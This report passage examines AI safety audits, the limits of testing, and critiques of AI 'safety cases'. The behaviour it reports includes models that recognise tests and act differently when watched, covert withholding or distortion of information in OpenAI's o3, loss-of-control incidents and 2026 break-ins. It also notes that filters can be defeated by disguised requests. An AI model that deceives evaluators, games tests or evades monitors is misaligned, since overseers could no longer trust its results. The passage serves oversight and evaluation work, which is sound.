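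Two American states have put outside checks into law. Illinois requires audits from 2028, and California provides for a registry of auditors. A company can't withdraw from a legal duty as it can from a pledge. How much an audit reveals will depend on whether the auditor has to test safeguards or only read about them, and on how much the public can see. A registry can help people identify auditors and check whether they have ties to the companies they examine, but an auditor's registration isn't evidence that any particular safeguard works.

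California has also sued OpenAI over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general described as a loss of control. Lawsuits can make documents public, as they did with the Therac-25, but usually after the harm has happened.

More proposals followed in late 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. By 1 December OpenAI had also proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed level of capability. InfoCom reports that OpenAI did not specify who would enforce this. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It published its models' past scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its internal code. A safeguard triggered by a certain score would be hard to check if only the developer can calculate that score. OpenAI's chief scientist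 also conceded that such scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

### What testing cannot settle

Tests can put an upper limit on how often a safeguard fails on cases like those tested, but they can't show that it has no flaws. An attacker looks for cases the tests didn't cover. A filter that misses one random request in a million may miss every request disguised in a particular way, and whoever finds that disguise can use it repeatedly. A measured failure rate is therefore more informative about accidents than about attacks. For attacks, it is more useful to know how long skilled people tried to get through, what access they had and whether the developer had fixed the flaws they found earlier.

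Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that Robinson raised this possibility about recent models. OpenAI and Apollo reported in OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that a training method had cut covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% in tests of OpenAI's o3. OpenAI warned that growing awareness of tests might have distorted the result.

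Passing tests is weaker evidence of safety if a model can recognise when it is being tested. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 tests, the rule of thumb used for the Therac-25 puts its rate of misbehaviour below 3/300, or 1%. But if the model recognises 80% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 60 are informative, and the limit rises to 3/60, or 5%. If it recognises every test, the results provide no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

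A model's ability to recognise a test affects tests of its intentions far more than tests of the equipment around it. A scripted connection attempt has the same result whatever the model believes. Evaluators can also study records of real use, as Apollo plans to do. A model will find it harder to recognise this as a test, but the records contain only the dangerous opportunities that happened to arise.

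### Secrecy and paperwork

Publishing details about a safeguard, such as a list of prompts that defeat a filter, can help attackers. Anthropic gives this as one reason for showing sensitive material to evaluators instead of the public. But a developer could publish the date of the last test, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded without revealing how any of them worked. It could release more after fixing any flaws the test found.

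Besides withholding information for security reasons, Anthropic withholds commercially sensitive information, such as details of its training. According to CNA, a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. If an evaluator is allowed to say publicly that a redaction matters, readers have some protection against a company that labels an embarrassing fact a trade secret.

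Audits can also turn into paperwork, as happened with the Nimrod. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports an argument by Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, that six people can't audit a frontier AI developer and that whatever they don't reach is "sampling error dressed up as assurance". The number of transcripts supports his argument. At ten minutes each, six people reading full time would finish about 60,000 a year, or roughly one in 8,000 of those that Anthropic searched by machine after the break-ins.

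Leaving the reading to AI can make an investigation less reliable. Two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

Six people can still find out a lot if they run tests instead of trying to read everything. They could test the network block themselves, choose without warning which alert to follow up, and plant misbehaviour to see whether the monitor and the staff respond. Someone could also test the auditors by giving them a safety case with a known gap.

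### Whether AI testing amounts to safety engineering

A more basic criticism is that AI developers have borrowed the words of safety engineering without its methods. Khlaaf and Myers West make this argument about military uses of AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. In established practice, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then show that the system stays within that limit for a particular use in a defined environment. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

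Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers reverse or skip these steps. Developers test general abilities instead of a particular use, probe models for harmful outputs without defining the setting, and claim that a model will not cause "catastrophe" without giving a number. In aviation, by comparison, regulators approve a specific design against specific requirements, and no test covers vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West warn that terms such as "safety case" can mislead the officials who approve a system into thinking that it meets established standards. That would be false assurance, although they do not trace a particular approval to it.

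Test results support part of the criticism. Under the industrial scheme that governed overfill protection at fuel depots, a safeguard must fail fewer than one in ten times it is needed to reach the lowest level, and fewer than one in 10,000 to reach the highest. An AI judge that missed 10.5% of dangerous actions in Yang's tests would narrowly miss the lowest level. A judge combined with fixed rules, which missed 1.3%, would reach that level but not the next. The industrial levels also require evidence about design and maintenance that test cases cannot supply.

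The criticism is weaker in two places. First, Khlaaf and Myers West, writing in 2025, treat worries about models acting harmfully on their own as speculative, a view that the break-ins of 2026 make harder to defend. Second, some AI safeguards operate in a defined setting. An offline training run has a fixed set of machines and a clear forbidden event, so engineers could set a required failure rate for its network block and stop command and test them much as they would a high-level switch.

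Nobody has yet agreed on a comparable limit for a general-purpose model in public use. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, "safe enough" means only that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable and who decides. A safety case also applies only "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Until a developer can name the context and the limit, OpenAI's term "structured safety documentation" is more accurate than "safety case" and less likely to suggest the rigour of an aircraft certificate.
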